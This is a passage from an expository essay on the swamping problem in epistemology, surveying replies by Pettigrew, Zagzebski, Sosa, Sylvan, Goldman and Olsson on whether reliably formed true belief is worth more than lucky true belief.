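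*A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem* (2023) differs from both Carter and Jarvis's response and Bjelde's. It keeps truth as the only basic good and appeals to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, meaning facts about what would or could have happened. For instance, if the right road had been a different one, the map-reader might still have found it, while the guesser would probably have gone wrong. But a reliable machine would also have made good coffee from a different bag of beans, and that doesn't improve the cup on the table, so anyone who gives this kind of reply has to explain why beliefs are different from coffee.

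### Once a belief is true, does it matter how likely it was?

Richard Pettigrew challenges the swamping argument using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Pettigrew (2018), in *A veritist's reply to the Swamping Problem*, traces the argument to a principle that H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley call Chance Neutrality. Write V(X) for how much a person values X. For an outcome X that had chance α of happening, the principle is:

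V(X, and X had chance α) = V(X)

Once we know how things turned out, how likely they were to turn out that way makes no difference to their value. A true belief is worth the same whether it had a 90% or a 10% chance of being true.

Stefánsson and Bradley think that a rational person can reject this. They start with two other principles. One is that the value of an uncertain prospect is the average of the values of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how confident you are in each. The other is that, if all you know about something is its chance, your confidence in it should match that chance. For a gamble that gives X with chance α and otherwise gives Y, these principles imply:

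V(gamble) = α × V(X, won in this gamble) + (1 − α) × V(Y, won in this gamble)

If Chance Neutrality is true, we can delete "won in this gamble":

V(gamble) = α × V(X) + (1 − α) × V(Y)

This result, called Linearity, means that a gamble is worth the expected value of its outcomes. So, given the two starting principles, anyone who can rationally violate Linearity can rationally violate Chance Neutrality.

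Many people do violate Linearity, as a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais shows. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets, and the options pay as follows:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| L2 | £1m | £5m | £0 |
| L3 | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| L4 | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 guarantees them a million, but prefer L4 to L3. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so they can't justify the switch. On the remaining eleven tickets, L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4. So if Linearity holds, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 must also prefer L3 to L4, however they value the sums of money. Stefánsson and Bradley think the common preferences are rational, so they reject Linearity.

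This removes a premise of the swamping argument, but Pettigrew also wants to show that a veritist can value a justified true belief more. He adapts a theory of risk from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a function r adjusts probabilities to reflect a person's attitude to risk. Let R be the value of being right when you were certain to be right, and W the value of being wrong when you were certain to be wrong. A belief that had chance α of being true then has these values:

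- If it is true: R × r(α)/α
- If it is false: W × (1 − r(α))/(1 − α)

Pettigrew suggests r(x) = (ax + 1 − a)x, where a is a positive number less than (R − W)/R. With R = 10, W = 2 and a = 0.5, the values are:

| | Had a 90% chance of being true | Had a 10% chance of being true |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| False belief | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The map-reader's true belief is now worth more than the guesser's, and the doctor's false belief is worth more than the quack's. Pettigrew can say that truth is still the only fundamental source of value, because the difference in each pair comes from the person's attitude to risk.

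The reply is ingenious, but people can be cautious about gambles without giving up Chance Neutrality. As Pettigrew acknowledges, Buchak keeps it and gives up the averaging principle instead. Her choice seems more natural. Someone might prefer £20 for certain to a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. With another of Pettigrew's risk functions, r(x) = x³, the toss is worth only 12.5 to her, which explains her preference. But on his version, it is worth so little because she values £100 won on the toss as if it were £25. Most cautious people don't feel that way about money they have already won, because what worried them was the chance of losing.

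The ranking of false beliefs also depends on Pettigrew's requirement that W be positive, which gives some value even to a belief that was certain to be false. Many veritists think that a false belief has negative value. If we set W at −2, the doctor's false belief scores −2.9 and the quack's −2.1, so her careful work makes her belief worse. A different r can reverse this result, but as long as W is negative, no single r ranks both the true beliefs and the false beliefs by how likely they were to be true.

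Pettigrew also acknowledges that his model makes it *permissible*, but not compulsory, to prefer justified true beliefs. Someone who is indifferent to risk won't have this preference and isn't making a mistake, so this is a weaker answer than Meno was looking for.

A reliabilist may not need risk aversion. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* shows that someone can keep Linearity and still reject Chance Neutrality. For example, we could give a belief half a point for being true and add half of the chance it had of being true. With chances of 90% and 10% again, a reliably formed truth scores 0.95 and a lucky truth 0.55, while a reliably formed falsehood scores 0.45 and an unreliably formed one 0.05. Methods with those success rates still average 0.9 and 0.1, as they did when only truth counted. This gives the ranking that most people want, but it openly counts the chance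 of truth as a second good alongside truth, which a veritist can hardly accept.

### Two patients and one kidney

The case against Chance Neutrality looks stronger when other people are involved. Ann and Bob have equal needs and prospects, and both need a kidney, but the hospital has only one. In one version, the surgeon gives it to Ann because he likes her. In another, he tosses a fair coin and Ann wins. Ann recovers and Bob goes without in both versions, but many people think the second is better because the coin toss gave Bob a fair chance, which still seems to matter after he has lost.

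The coin toss, however, is the better procedure because it treats Bob fairly. It doesn't improve the kidney or Ann's health. A reliabilist needs a case in which making the good outcome *more* likely adds value after the outcome has arrived, but the coin toss isn't valuable as a means to Ann's getting the kidney, since it cut her chance from certainty to one half.

It is also hard to see how fairness applies to belief. The guesser who picks the right road treats no one unfairly. Some beliefs do affect a person who is owed careful treatment. A juror who finds a defendant guilty by tossing a coin wrongs him, even if he is guilty. But this is a moral complaint about how the juror treated the defendant, and it gives us no reason to think the juror's belief is better or worse from the standpoint of getting at the truth.

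### A single belief, with everything else fixed

The Swamping Thesis is safe when we compare two items that both have the relevant good and hold everything else fixed. This is partly because it claims so little. If a property matters only as a means to a good that both items already have, the property adds no further value.

The harder task is to show that true beliefs meet these conditions. Reliability must be valuable only as a means, and only as a means to the truth of this belief now, not of later or other beliefs. We must take it as given that the belief is true. Finally, a true belief must be worth the same however likely it was to be true, which Pettigrew denies and most veritists would probably accept. Reliabilists can more easily argue that reliability isn't a mere means, or that looking at one belief at one moment leaves out what makes reliability valuable.

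## Could reliability have value that is not merely a means?

Someone can accept the Swamping Thesis and still think the map-reader's belief is better than the guesser's, as long as her careful method is good for some reason besides leading to the truth. It is hard to say what that reason is, and just as hard to explain how it makes the *belief* better.

### Belief as a product

Zagzebski argues that finding extra value in the method isn't enough. An espresso machine might be a handsome antique, worth having even if it never makes another cup, but that doesn't make its espresso taste better. She makes the same point against the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who bases knowledge on properly functioning faculties. Proper functioning may well be good, but a properly functioning machine doesn't improve the coffee any more than a reliable one does.

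A reliabilist who holds that reliability is good for its own sake escapes Pritchard's argument, but still has to explain how the value of a reliable process makes the beliefs it produces more valuable.

Zagzebski blames what she calls the "machine-product model". Epistemologists often describe a belief as the "output" of a process, which suggests that the belief is separate from the process and could equally well have come from a different one. She proposes that knowing is related to the knower as an act is to an agent. In her view, an act is part of the agent and gets some of its value from the agent's motives. In an example of hers that Greco quotes, the sound of a human voice eases people's pain, although nobody has noticed. Chatting near someone in pain would then do them good, but relieving their pain out of compassion would be better. The effect is the same in both cases, so it can't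 explain the difference in value.

For beliefs, she takes this motive to be love of truth, which she thinks lies behind intellectual virtues such as thoroughness and open-mindedness. If truth is worth having, it is also worth loving, and that love adds value to the beliefs it motivates. The map-reader may check her bearings because she cares about getting them right, while the guesser's belief has no such motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, knowing is a state that includes both the true belief and its source.

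Counting a thing's source as part of it can raise the total value without improving the thing itself. A cup of coffee together with the machine that made it is worth more than the coffee alone, but the coffee is no better. Zagzebski needs a closer connection between the source and what it produces. Motives do seem to provide one, since giving someone a present as a bribe is a different act from giving it out of affection.

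But plenty of knowledge doesn't seem to depend on a motive. When you hear rain on the roof, you believe it is raining whether or not you love the truth. Zagzebski thinks believing is generally voluntary, even when it isn't intentional, though she says her argument needs only the weaker claim that beliefs can have motives and that these motives can affect how good the beliefs are. That claim would explain why some knowledge is better than mere true belief, but not why the simplest perceptual knowledge is.

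### Credit for getting it right

Greco and Wayne Riggs think the extra value lies in the credit that a knower deserves. On their view, someone who knows is responsible for having a true belief, whereas someone who guesses correctly is just lucky. Zagzebski is sympathetic, but warns that this helps only if we have already given up the machine-product model, because espresso would taste the same even if the machine that made it could deserve credit for it.

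She complained that Ernest Sosa, who had proposed a similar solution, kept using the machine-product model while he did so. In his 2021 reply to Pritchard, Sosa rejects the model explicitly. He grants that the swamping objection would succeed if beliefs were like maps, because an accurate map will get you to Larissa even if the cartographer was guessing. But he thinks a belief is more like the cartographer's performance than like the map. It is an attempt to get something right, and he judges attempts by three principles:

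- Success is better than failure.
- Competence is better than incompetence.
- Success through competence is better than success by luck.

Sosa uses these principles to judge an attempt only as an attempt, so he isn't claiming that skilful success is always good overall. Lee Harvey Oswald's shot at President Kennedy was excellent as a shot but deplorable as an action.

Sosa also thinks that attempts to say something true can have different aims. A quiz contestant only has to give the right answer to win the prize, so a lucky guess gives her everything she was trying for. An oncologist making a diagnosis is trying to get it right *through competence*, so a lucky guess would fall short. This is a neat way to keep the Swamping Thesis. If the oncologist's aim includes competence, a lucky truth lacks the good she was after, so that good can't swamp anything. A strict veritist might object that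 Sosa has added a second good to truth. He replies that truth through competence is itself a kind of truth, which seems a little too convenient.

The more general version of the argument depends on the value of achievements. A success that someone brings about through skill is an achievement, achievements are valuable for their own sake in a way that lucky successes aren't, and knowledge is an achievement. Some achievements are trivial and others are wicked, but defenders can answer that every achievement has *some* final value simply as an achievement, even if that value is tiny or outweighed by harm.

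Jason Baehr thinks credit theories give us reason to deny that knowledge is worth more than true belief. If we admire a success partly because it was worth achieving, then credit for a worthless success may be worth nothing. Someone who painstakingly counts the tiles on a station floor deserves credit for getting the number right, but if the number doesn't matter, it isn't obvious that the credit does. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks knowledge is always better than true belief, but less serious if, as Pritchard allows, knowledge only has to be better sometimes.

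Philosophers also dispute whether knowledge is an achievement at all. Imagine an archer who hits the only target on the range that isn't protected by a hidden force field. She was lucky to choose that target, but hitting it still seems to be an achievement. Now imagine a driver who looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing barn façades. His true belief that it is a barn should be an achievement too, but many philosophers have denied that he knows it is a barn. (Other people are less strict. The encyclopedia mentions a study in which over 80% of participants said that he knows.)

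Jennifer Lackey describes a case suggesting that people can know things without achieving much. A visitor to Chicago asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower and gets accurate ones. She now seems to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the person who told her. She deserves a little, since she wouldn't have asked just anyone or believed just any answer. I think this is the more worrying case for credit theories, because people learn so much of what they know from each other. If credit is what makes knowledge better than a lucky guess, much of our knowledge may be only slightly better than one.

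### Princess Diana's dress

Zagzebski assumes that a valuable source can't improve a belief while remaining separate from it. Berit Brogaard rejects this assumption, which she traces to a view she calls "Moorean", after G. E. Moore. On this view, two things with the same intrinsic properties must be equally valuable. A thing's intrinsic properties are the ones it has in itself, regardless of its history or its relations to other things. If the Moorean view is right, knowledge can be better than true belief only if the two differ intrinsically, so the source has to become part of the state of knowing.

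Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen have argued that the Moorean view is wrong. The usual illustration of their position is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An exact replica would have the same fabric and stitching, but people would value the original more because Diana owned it. Having belonged to Diana isn't an intrinsic property of the dress. Yet an admirer might treasure it without planning to sell it or show it to anyone, so she doesn't seem to value it merely as a means. The dress would then have final value because of its history.

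If this is possible for dresses, it could be possible for beliefs, and a true belief might be better because of the separate process that produced it. Zagzebski's espresso example can't rule this out, because it shows only that coffee doesn't get value from its history in this way.

But the dress is special because people already care about Diana, and they don't care about her as a means to dresses. If we care about a reliable process only because it leads to truth, we don't value it the way people value Diana. Brogaard's reply explains how a belief could get value from its source, but a reliabilist must still explain why the source is valuable as more than a means to truth. Two possible answers appeal to more than reliability. One is that the process belongs to the person's stable cognitive character, which may be good independently of its results. Another is that how she came to hold the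 belief makes its truth a credit to her.

Michael Brady tries to show that reliability is valuable as more than a means. He starts from the idea that a thing is valuable if it is a fitting object of attitudes such as love or admiration. Some of these attitudes are active, meaning that they involve pursuing their object. Brady thinks we can fittingly pursue reliably formed true beliefs, but not accidental ones, because trying to get true beliefs by unreliable means would conflict with loving the truth. This seems correct as advice about what to pursue. However, it would also make little sense to seek good coffee from unreliable machines, and a good cup from such a machine is still no worse once you have it.

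### Respecting the truth

A veritist can also deny, as Sylvan does, that everything else of epistemic value must be a means to truth. Appreciating a beautiful painting is good only because beauty is good, but it doesn't usually create more beauty. The appreciation's value derives from the value of beauty without being instrumental. Similarly, people who value friendship look after the friends they have and needn't try to make as many as possible.

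Sylvan adapts a principle from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. If something is good for its own sake from a certain point of view, then fitting ways of valuing it are also good from that point of view, and so are the acts and attitudes that manifest them. If Alice helps someone because she cares about helping, and Beatrice does the same thing as a publicity stunt, Alice's act seems better. Her concern is good only because helping people is good, yet her success in helping doesn't swamp the value of her concern. Alice's attempt still seems better if both fail through bad luck.

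Beliefs, on Sylvan's account, answer to a norm of accuracy, which is that it is correct to believe something if and only if it is true. He distinguishes four ways of valuing accuracy, and uses them to explain what is good about four kinds of belief:

| Way of valuing accuracy | What it involves | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Being disposed to believe something only if it is likely given what you already believe about the reasons | Coherent |
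| Weak respect | Being disposed to believe it only if it is likely given how things seem to you | Rational |
| Strong respect | Being disposed to believe it only if it is objectively likely given the facts apparent to you | Justified |
| Compliance | Having strong respect, and being right as a manifestation of it | Knowledge |

The last step excludes luck. Sylvan illustrates it with two people buying a birthday present. Doris hears from a usually reliable source that her friend Jim loves the films of Nicolas Roeg, so she buys him *The Man Who Fell to Earth*. The source is wrong, but Jim has recently become obsessed with David Bowie, who stars in the film. Elise buys Jim the same film because she knows he loves Bowie. Both are being good friends and both presents are welcome, but only Elise succeeds because of her sensitivity to what Jim would like. Sylvan thinks that complying with a norm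 as Elise does is the most proper response to it. He can therefore rank knowledge above the other three kinds of belief without treating it as a second fundamental good.

Respecting the truth, as Sylvan understands it, doesn't require any special feeling, or even thinking about truth, so someone who simply believes that it is raining can do it. A person respects the truth by responding to the evidence rather than believing whatever is comforting. Sylvan compares this with Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck is responding to the real moral reasons, even though he doesn't recognise them as such.

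A harder objection again concerns products. If a painter who loves beauty produces a beautiful painting, her love doesn't seem to make the painting any more beautiful. Sylvan replies that a manifestation of a good attitude is different from a mere product of it. The painter's choices manifest her love of beauty, but the finished canvas may only result from it. If we do think the artist's intentions make a work better, he says, we should count the work as a manifestation. This makes his principle difficult to test, because whenever an attitude's value doesn't carry over to its result, he can call the result a mere product. He also needs beliefs to be more like the painter's choices than like the canvas, so he relies on much the same contrast as Zagzebski.

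Joseph Bjelde, who defends evidence monism, asks why knowledge is epistemically better than true belief when it is no more true. This version of the swamping problem doesn't mention means, so it can arise even for views on which the extra value is derivative but not instrumental. Greco, for instance, suggests that knowledge gets epistemic value from having truth as a constituent. But a lucky guess that turns out right also has truth as a constituent, so this can't be what makes knowledge better.

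In his earlier paper, Sylvan answers the general worry by rejecting the principle that derivative value of any kind adds nothing once the more fundamental good is present. He argues that a situation in which someone fittingly admires a good thing is better than one that merely contains the good thing. That seems right, and Alice's act suggests that the good thing and the response to it can even belong to the same act. So a non-instrumental view can avoid swamping, but only if it identifies something in knowledge that the lucky guess lacks. Both contain truth, but only knowledge involves respect for truth.

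### The miser's mistake

Alvin Goldman wants an answer that works for ordinary reliabilism and doesn't appeal to motives or respect. In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) propose a process called value autonomization. When one type of thing regularly causes another type that is valuable, the first type tends to inherit value from the second. Each token of the first type then inherits value from its type, even if it never causes anything good itself. Goldman prefers this solution to the other one in the paper.

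Their simplest example is money. Having money often leads to pleasure and satisfaction, so people come to regard having it as valuable, even when they never spend it. Pritchard points out that this gives money only instrumental value. If reliability also had only instrumental value, the swamping argument would still work.

Goldman and Olsson's other example is more promising. They assume that moral value belongs mainly to actions. Kind motives regularly lead to good actions, so we come to value the motives too, even when no good action follows, and we naturally think of them as good in themselves. In the same way, reliable processes regularly lead to true beliefs, so they might acquire a value that no longer depends on what they produce in a particular case. The doctor whose careful tests misled her would then have something of value that the quack lacks.

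Pritchard agrees that this would block the swamping argument, and even that a veritist could accept it, since the value would still come from truth originally. But he thinks valuing reliability in this way would be a kind of fetishism. A miser starts out wanting money for what it can buy and ends up wanting it for its own sake, which is a mistake because money isn't valuable for its own sake. Similarly, autonomization may describe how people come to value reliability for its own sake, but it doesn't follow that reliability *is* valuable in that way.

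Goldman could insist that reliability is more like a kind motive than like money. Pritchard replies that morality is a special case. A morally good action is normally good without qualification, so it is reasonable to think that the motives behind it are too. True belief is good from the epistemic point of view, but it may not be good for its own sake from any wider one. Greco disagrees about true belief, suggesting that truth is a moral good or something like one, and that the coffee example is misleading because good coffee isn't valuable for its own sake.

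Even if Greco is right, Zagzebski's example of the soothing voice casts doubt on Goldman and Olsson's account of how motives get their value. In her example, talking near people in pain regularly relieves it. People who discovered this would have good reason to talk more, but idle chatter still wouldn't become as admirable as compassion. Compassion therefore doesn't seem to be good in itself because of a good track record. Sylvan treats autonomization as an error theory, which explains why people think knowledge is better without requiring them to be right. Autonomization is more convincing when understood that way, but it then leaves the map-reader's belief no better than the guesser's.

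### How much of an agent does each account need?

Value autonomization applies to any process that regularly leads to something good, whether or not the process belongs to an agent. Final value from history doesn't require an agent either. A dress can have such value because it belonged to Diana, even though it can't deserve credit for that. An agent is needed only if the valuable part of the history is something like credit or good character.

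Zagzebski's account is the most demanding, because it requires a believer with motives. Greco, Riggs and Sosa require someone to whom a success can be attributed, though Sosa doesn't require her to be aware of what she is doing. He thinks a person who reaches automatically for a glass of water may be relying on a premise she accepts subconsciously, and he counts this acceptance as a kind of act. He suggests that we may need to explain some animal behaviour in the same way.

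Sylvan's solution requires a believer who is sensitive to reasons, and he argues that reliability doesn't guarantee this. A brain lesion might give someone a reliable way of forming beliefs without their knowing it. Sylvan denies that such a person is responding fittingly to the truth, so he thinks simple reliabilists can't use his solution.

Sylvan presses a similar point against Sosa, using a child who sees an apple on a table and an equally reliable clairvoyant 400 miles away who forms beliefs about the child's surroundings. He thinks the child's belief is better, but if competence is just a reliable disposition, both beliefs manifest it equally. Sosa can say that the clairvoyant lacks a second, reflective kind of knowledge, which involves competently assessing one's own beliefs. But the child may lack it too, because she may be too young to think about her beliefs. Sylvan concludes that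 a theory like Sosa's must either leave the difference unexplained or treat competence as a way of respecting truth.

A reliabilist could reply that the two beliefs are equally good, and that clairvoyance seems worse only because it is so strange. Sylvan finds this implausible, but he concedes that animals may have a kind of knowledge that doesn't involve reasons, and he says it is far from obvious that this kind is better than mere true belief.

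## Is a reliably formed true belief better because of what it promises?

Besides value autonomization, Goldman and Olsson proposed the conditional probability solution, which Olsson prefers. It holds that knowing something is better than being right about it by luck because someone who has reached one truth by a reliable method will probably reach more truths by the same method. This explanation doesn't treat reliability as good for its own sake.

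### Three junctions

Olsson imagines a traveller who must take the correct road at each of three junctions to reach Larissa. At the first junction he asks a local resident, who correctly tells him to go right and offers to come with him for the rest of the journey. In one version, the resident has a reliable way of telling which road is correct, such as a map or a good memory. In the other, the resident is guessing, though the traveller doesn't realise it. According to simple reliabilism, the traveller knows which road to take in the first version but not in the second.

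Olsson gives no figures, but it is easy to add some. Suppose the reliable guide picks the correct road nine times out of ten, the guessing guide might as well be tossing a coin, and each choice is independent of the others. Once the traveller has taken the first road, these are his chances of getting the other two junctions right:

- With the reliable guide: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- With the guessing guide: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

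He has the same true belief about the first junction in both versions, but he is more than three times as likely to reach Larissa if his guide is reliable. Olsson and Jönsson (2011), in *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs*, state the general claim as an inequality:

P(S acquires further true beliefs of a similar kind | S knows that p) > P(S acquires further true beliefs of a similar kind | S merely truly believes that p)

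S is any person and p is any truth. "Knows" here means "has a reliably formed true belief". The probabilities are objective, so they depend on how good the guide actually is, whatever the traveller thinks.

Goldman and Olsson compare having a thousand dollars with having a thousand dollars and a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning another thousand. The second option is clearly better, because the first thousand doesn't already include the money you might win. Likewise, the truth about the first junction doesn't already include the truth about the next two, so the chance of getting those right adds value without counting the same truth twice.

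The philosopher Isaac Levi objected, in correspondence with Olsson, that inquirers attach no value now to truths they might reach later. Olsson designed the example of the three junctions as a reply. If a friend could warn the traveller that his guide had just been lucky, the traveller would surely want to hear it, even though the advice he had received was correct. Levi also doubted that anyone ever has to choose between knowing something and merely being right about it. Olsson concedes that people can't easily see this difference in their own beliefs, but the traveller's friend can see it from outside and recommend a better guide.

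### Four conditions

A reliable method promises further truths only if the world cooperates. Goldman and Olsson list four conditions, which they think normally hold:

- Non-uniqueness: someone who meets a problem is likely to meet similar ones later.
- Cross-temporal access: a method that someone has used once is usually available the next time.
- Learning: people tend to reuse a method if it caused no trouble before.
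- Generality: a method that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar situations.

If the reliable guide goes home after the first junction and the traveller has to guess the rest of the way, his chance falls to 0.25, the same as if he'd had a bad guide. But the conditions don't have to hold perfectly. If there's a 50% chance that the reliable guide stays, the traveller's chance is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53, still about twice his chance with a bad guide.

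An unreliable method can meet the first three conditions just as well. The traveller with the guessing guide will also come to more junctions, still have his guide, and see no reason to stop trusting the guide, but he can expect only more guesses.

Kvanvig's chocolate lists leave out the method behind a belief. Goldman and Olsson show why this matters with the example of John, a heavy smoker who comes to believe from reading tea leaves that he will get lung cancer. His belief may well be likely to be true, but the tea leaves won't help him answer his next question.

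Kvanvig also complained that any tendency of knowledge to last longer than mere true belief would be "highly contingent". The same complaint applies to the four conditions, since we can easily imagine a world where no problem ever comes up twice. Olsson (2007), in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, replies that the swamping argument doesn't rely on any empirical facts. If it worked, knowledge would be no better than true belief in any possible world, so a single world where it is better would be enough to refute the argument. (This assumes that the extra value is of the kind that the argument denies, which Pritchard would dispute.)

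Goldman and Olsson add that ordinary generalisations can be true despite exceptions. Birds fly, although birds covered in oil don't, and money is good to have, although some people are killed for theirs. This seems a good enough answer to the charge of contingency. Kvanvig wants knowledge to be better than true belief in every case, but few people would be disappointed to learn that it is only nearly always better.

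Showing that the conditions normally hold is harder, because it requires evidence. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023), in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*, acknowledge that Goldman and Olsson didn't supply this evidence in any detail, and they look for it in cognitive science. They interpret the four conditions as an account of what it takes for an organism to be epistemically adapted to its environment, and they intend it to cover a broad range of organisms that have something like beliefs. This interpretation makes the conditions look less like a convenient list, because a creature whose problems never recurred, or whose methods stopped working after one use, would get little benefit from being able to learn. It also suggests that knowledge should lose its extra value when a creature ends up somewhere that its old methods don't suit.

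### Would the guesser have done just as well?

Suppose a driver guesses the right road while a good map sits unused in his glove compartment. He has both a true belief and a reliable method. Erik Carlson asked Olsson why this driver should be any worse off than one who looked at the map. Olsson answers that the conditions about access and learning concern methods that people actually use. Someone who has just used a map successfully is more likely to use it at the next junction than someone who left it in the glove compartment.

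Joachim Horvath's objection is similar but harder to answer. Suppose a woman learns something by looking. In the most similar situation where she believes the same truth without knowing it, she has more plausibly asked an unreliable acquaintance who happened to be right than suffered serious damage to her eyesight. Her eyesight would then be as good as ever, so her chances of forming true beliefs in future would seem to be the same.

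Olsson has two replies. The first is that asking the acquaintance matters because people tend to reuse a method that has caused no trouble, so she will probably ask him again. The second is that her eyesight might have been only slightly worse, falling just below the threshold for reliability. On the second reply, the inequality still holds, but the difference may be too small to explain much. If the threshold is 90%, a guide who is right 90% of the time has a 0.81 chance of getting both remaining junctions right, while a guide who is right 89% of the time has a 0.79 chance. Hardly anyone would care about this difference, yet one guide gives the traveller knowledge and the other doesn't.

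Jäger (2011) argues in *Reliability and Future True Belief* that using a reliable method can even leave you with fewer true beliefs. In the paper's example, you are driving to Larissa and will come to five crossroads. In one scenario, you use a fairly reliable navigation system that happens to get the first two right and the next three wrong. In the other, you think the system is broken and guess correctly at the first two crossroads. You then stop at a service station and buy a much better system, which gets the last three right. You end up with more true beliefs in the second scenario because you didn't start out with a reliable method.

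Olsson and Jönsson object that this breaks the learning condition, since the guesser changes his method without having had any trouble with it. But they give a better counterexample themselves. A driver who is nearly broke has a navigation device that he knows to be faulty. He can replace it with a fairly reliable one, or keep it until it breaks down completely, when his insurer will give him an excellent one. If he keeps the faulty device and it happens to give him a correct answer, he has a mere true belief. His long-term prospects are still better than if he had bought the fairly reliable device and got the same answer. Olsson and Jönsson grant that all four conditions can hold in such a case, but say that such cases are rare and that their inequality is a statistical claim, which rare exceptions don't refute.

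Jäger asks for statistics and doubts that the exceptions are rare, because people often keep using a passable method that they would have replaced with a better one if it had failed. This is a fair challenge. He is less fair when he takes the original claim to be that a reliable method *always* improves a person's chances when the conditions hold, since Goldman and Olsson said only that knowledge is normally more valuable. He suggests adding the condition that using the reliable method doesn't stop the person from getting a better one.

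Confirmation theory, which studies how evidence supports hypotheses, provides a more general reason to accept the inequality. Of the people who have a true belief about some question, some formed it reliably. Among everyone with that true belief, the rules of probability imply that having formed it reliably makes further true beliefs more likely if, and only if, further true beliefs make it more likely that the first was reliably formed.

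For example, suppose half the guides on the road to Larissa are reliable and half are guessing. After one correct answer, the chance that your guide is reliable is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. After three correct answers, it is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%. Anyone who rejects the inequality has to deny that a run of right answers is evidence of a good method. In Jäger's example, success at the last three crossroads might instead indicate that the driver had started by guessing and then bought the better system, but such cases don't seem typical.

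### Does the traveller have to trust his method?

Reliabilism is an externalist theory, meaning that people can know things without being able to tell that their methods are reliable. This lets reliabilists say that animals and small children have knowledge. But Goldman and Olsson first explained the learning condition using a driver who has reason to believe that his navigation system will work again and decides to rely on it. Jäger pointed out that if the extra value of knowledge depends on such thoughts, a creature that never thinks about its methods could have knowledge without the extra value.

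Olsson and Jönsson respond with a weaker condition, that people only need to be disposed to reuse a process when nothing has shown it to be unsuccessful. A creature could satisfy this just by doing what is easiest and responding as it did before. It wouldn't even have to abandon bad methods, since a stubborn creature with a good method would keep forming true beliefs.

Olsson and Jönsson also think people can drop a failing method without reflecting on it. Young children, for example, tend to assume that an unfamiliar word names something they don't already have a word for. This works well at first, but they eventually stop after many counterexamples. They don't consciously decide to stop, and most adults don't know they ever used the method. Olsson and Jönsson admit that this change might be due to general maturation rather than the method's poor record.

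Jäger objects with the example of a hiker who has lost his maps, has to guess which of two trails leads back to the valley, and guesses correctly. On his next hike he has a map and a compass, and he obviously won't guess again just because it worked last time. Jäger concludes that people reuse the methods they believe to be reliable, and that Olsson should accept that knowledge has its extra value only for people who have such beliefs about their own methods.

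The hiker example also raises a problem unrelated to externalism. If he guesses today and uses a map next time, his prospects are about as good as if he had used a map today. The inequality therefore works better for people who don't realise their method is bad, like the traveller who trusts his guide, than for someone who knows he is guessing. Yet people usually have the knowing guesser in mind when they contrast knowledge with a lucky guess.

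### Indicator value

Markus Werning objected that the conditional probability solution doesn't show knowledge to be a means to anything. Having a true belief about the first junction doesn't produce true beliefs about the second and third. Olsson agrees, but says that something can be valuable because of something else without being a means to it. It can have what he calls indicator value, which is the value of being a sign of something good, whether or not it causes that good. He takes an example from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in which medical test results show that a patient is healthy. We would call these good results, although they don't make the patient healthier. Similarly, Olsson thinks, knowledge is valuable as a sign of more true beliefs to come.

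Jäger and Wayne Davis have questioned whether Goldman and Olsson's argument is valid. A state doesn't obviously become better by making something good more likely, if this only means that the two tend to go together. For example, tearing up a healthy patient's test results does him no harm. We care about his health, and we seem to have no reason to care about the results as well, apart from the reassurance they give us.

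Olsson could say that a reliable guide is the reason the later turns go well, not merely a sign that they will. That's true, but the value would then be instrumental after all, and it would belong to the guide.

Even if indicator value is real, it doesn't last. Before the traveller sets off, his guide's reliability is a sign that the first answer will be right. Once we take it as given that the answer is right, the guide's reliability adds nothing, which is the original swamping problem. It is still a sign that the other two answers will be right, but only until the traveller has them. If he reaches Larissa after three lucky guesses, he has had as many true beliefs as he would have with a reliable guide. The conditional probability solution avoids swamping by relying on true beliefs he doesn't have yet, so it can't explain why knowledge would be better for someone with no junctions left.

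A further difficulty is that a reliably formed *false* belief seems to promise just as much. A member of the audience raised this at a 2008 workshop on Goldman's work, and Olsson has two answers. One is that a mistake may lead the traveller down a dead end and put him off a guide who is usually right. The other is that the value of a state depends both on whether the present belief is true and on what it promises. We can illustrate this by giving one point for each true belief about the three junctions, and assuming that the traveller keeps the same guide and reaches the other junctions whatever happens at the first:

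| | First belief true | First belief false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable guide | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 |
| Guessing guide | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Reliably formed true belief scores highest, as Olsson wants, but this way of scoring gives a strange result on a longer journey. With three more junctions after the first instead of two, a traveller with a reliable guide and a false belief about the first junction gets 2.7 points, more than the 2.5 for a traveller with a guessing guide and a true belief. That ranking makes sense for choosing a guide, but it's an odd way to compare two beliefs about the first junction.

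### The machine or the cup?

This is close to Pritchard's complaint that Goldman and Olsson confuse the value of the machine with the value of the cup. They had applied their solution to espresso, arguing that a reliable machine that makes you a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow if you still have it. But the prospect of another good cup doesn't change how today's tastes.

Olsson had already given a reply to Zagzebski that also applies to Pritchard. He grants that a cup of espresso is no better for coming from a reliable machine, but says we could instead compare two states of affairs, getting a good cup from a reliable machine and getting one from an unreliable machine. If you discover that your espresso came from a reliable machine, you may be pleasantly surprised, because you are in a better position than you thought. Olsson sees no clear reason to regard either comparison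 as more fundamental. In his later paper he accepts for the sake of argument that reliability doesn't make a true belief more valuable, but says that *knowing* could still be more valuable than merely believing truly.

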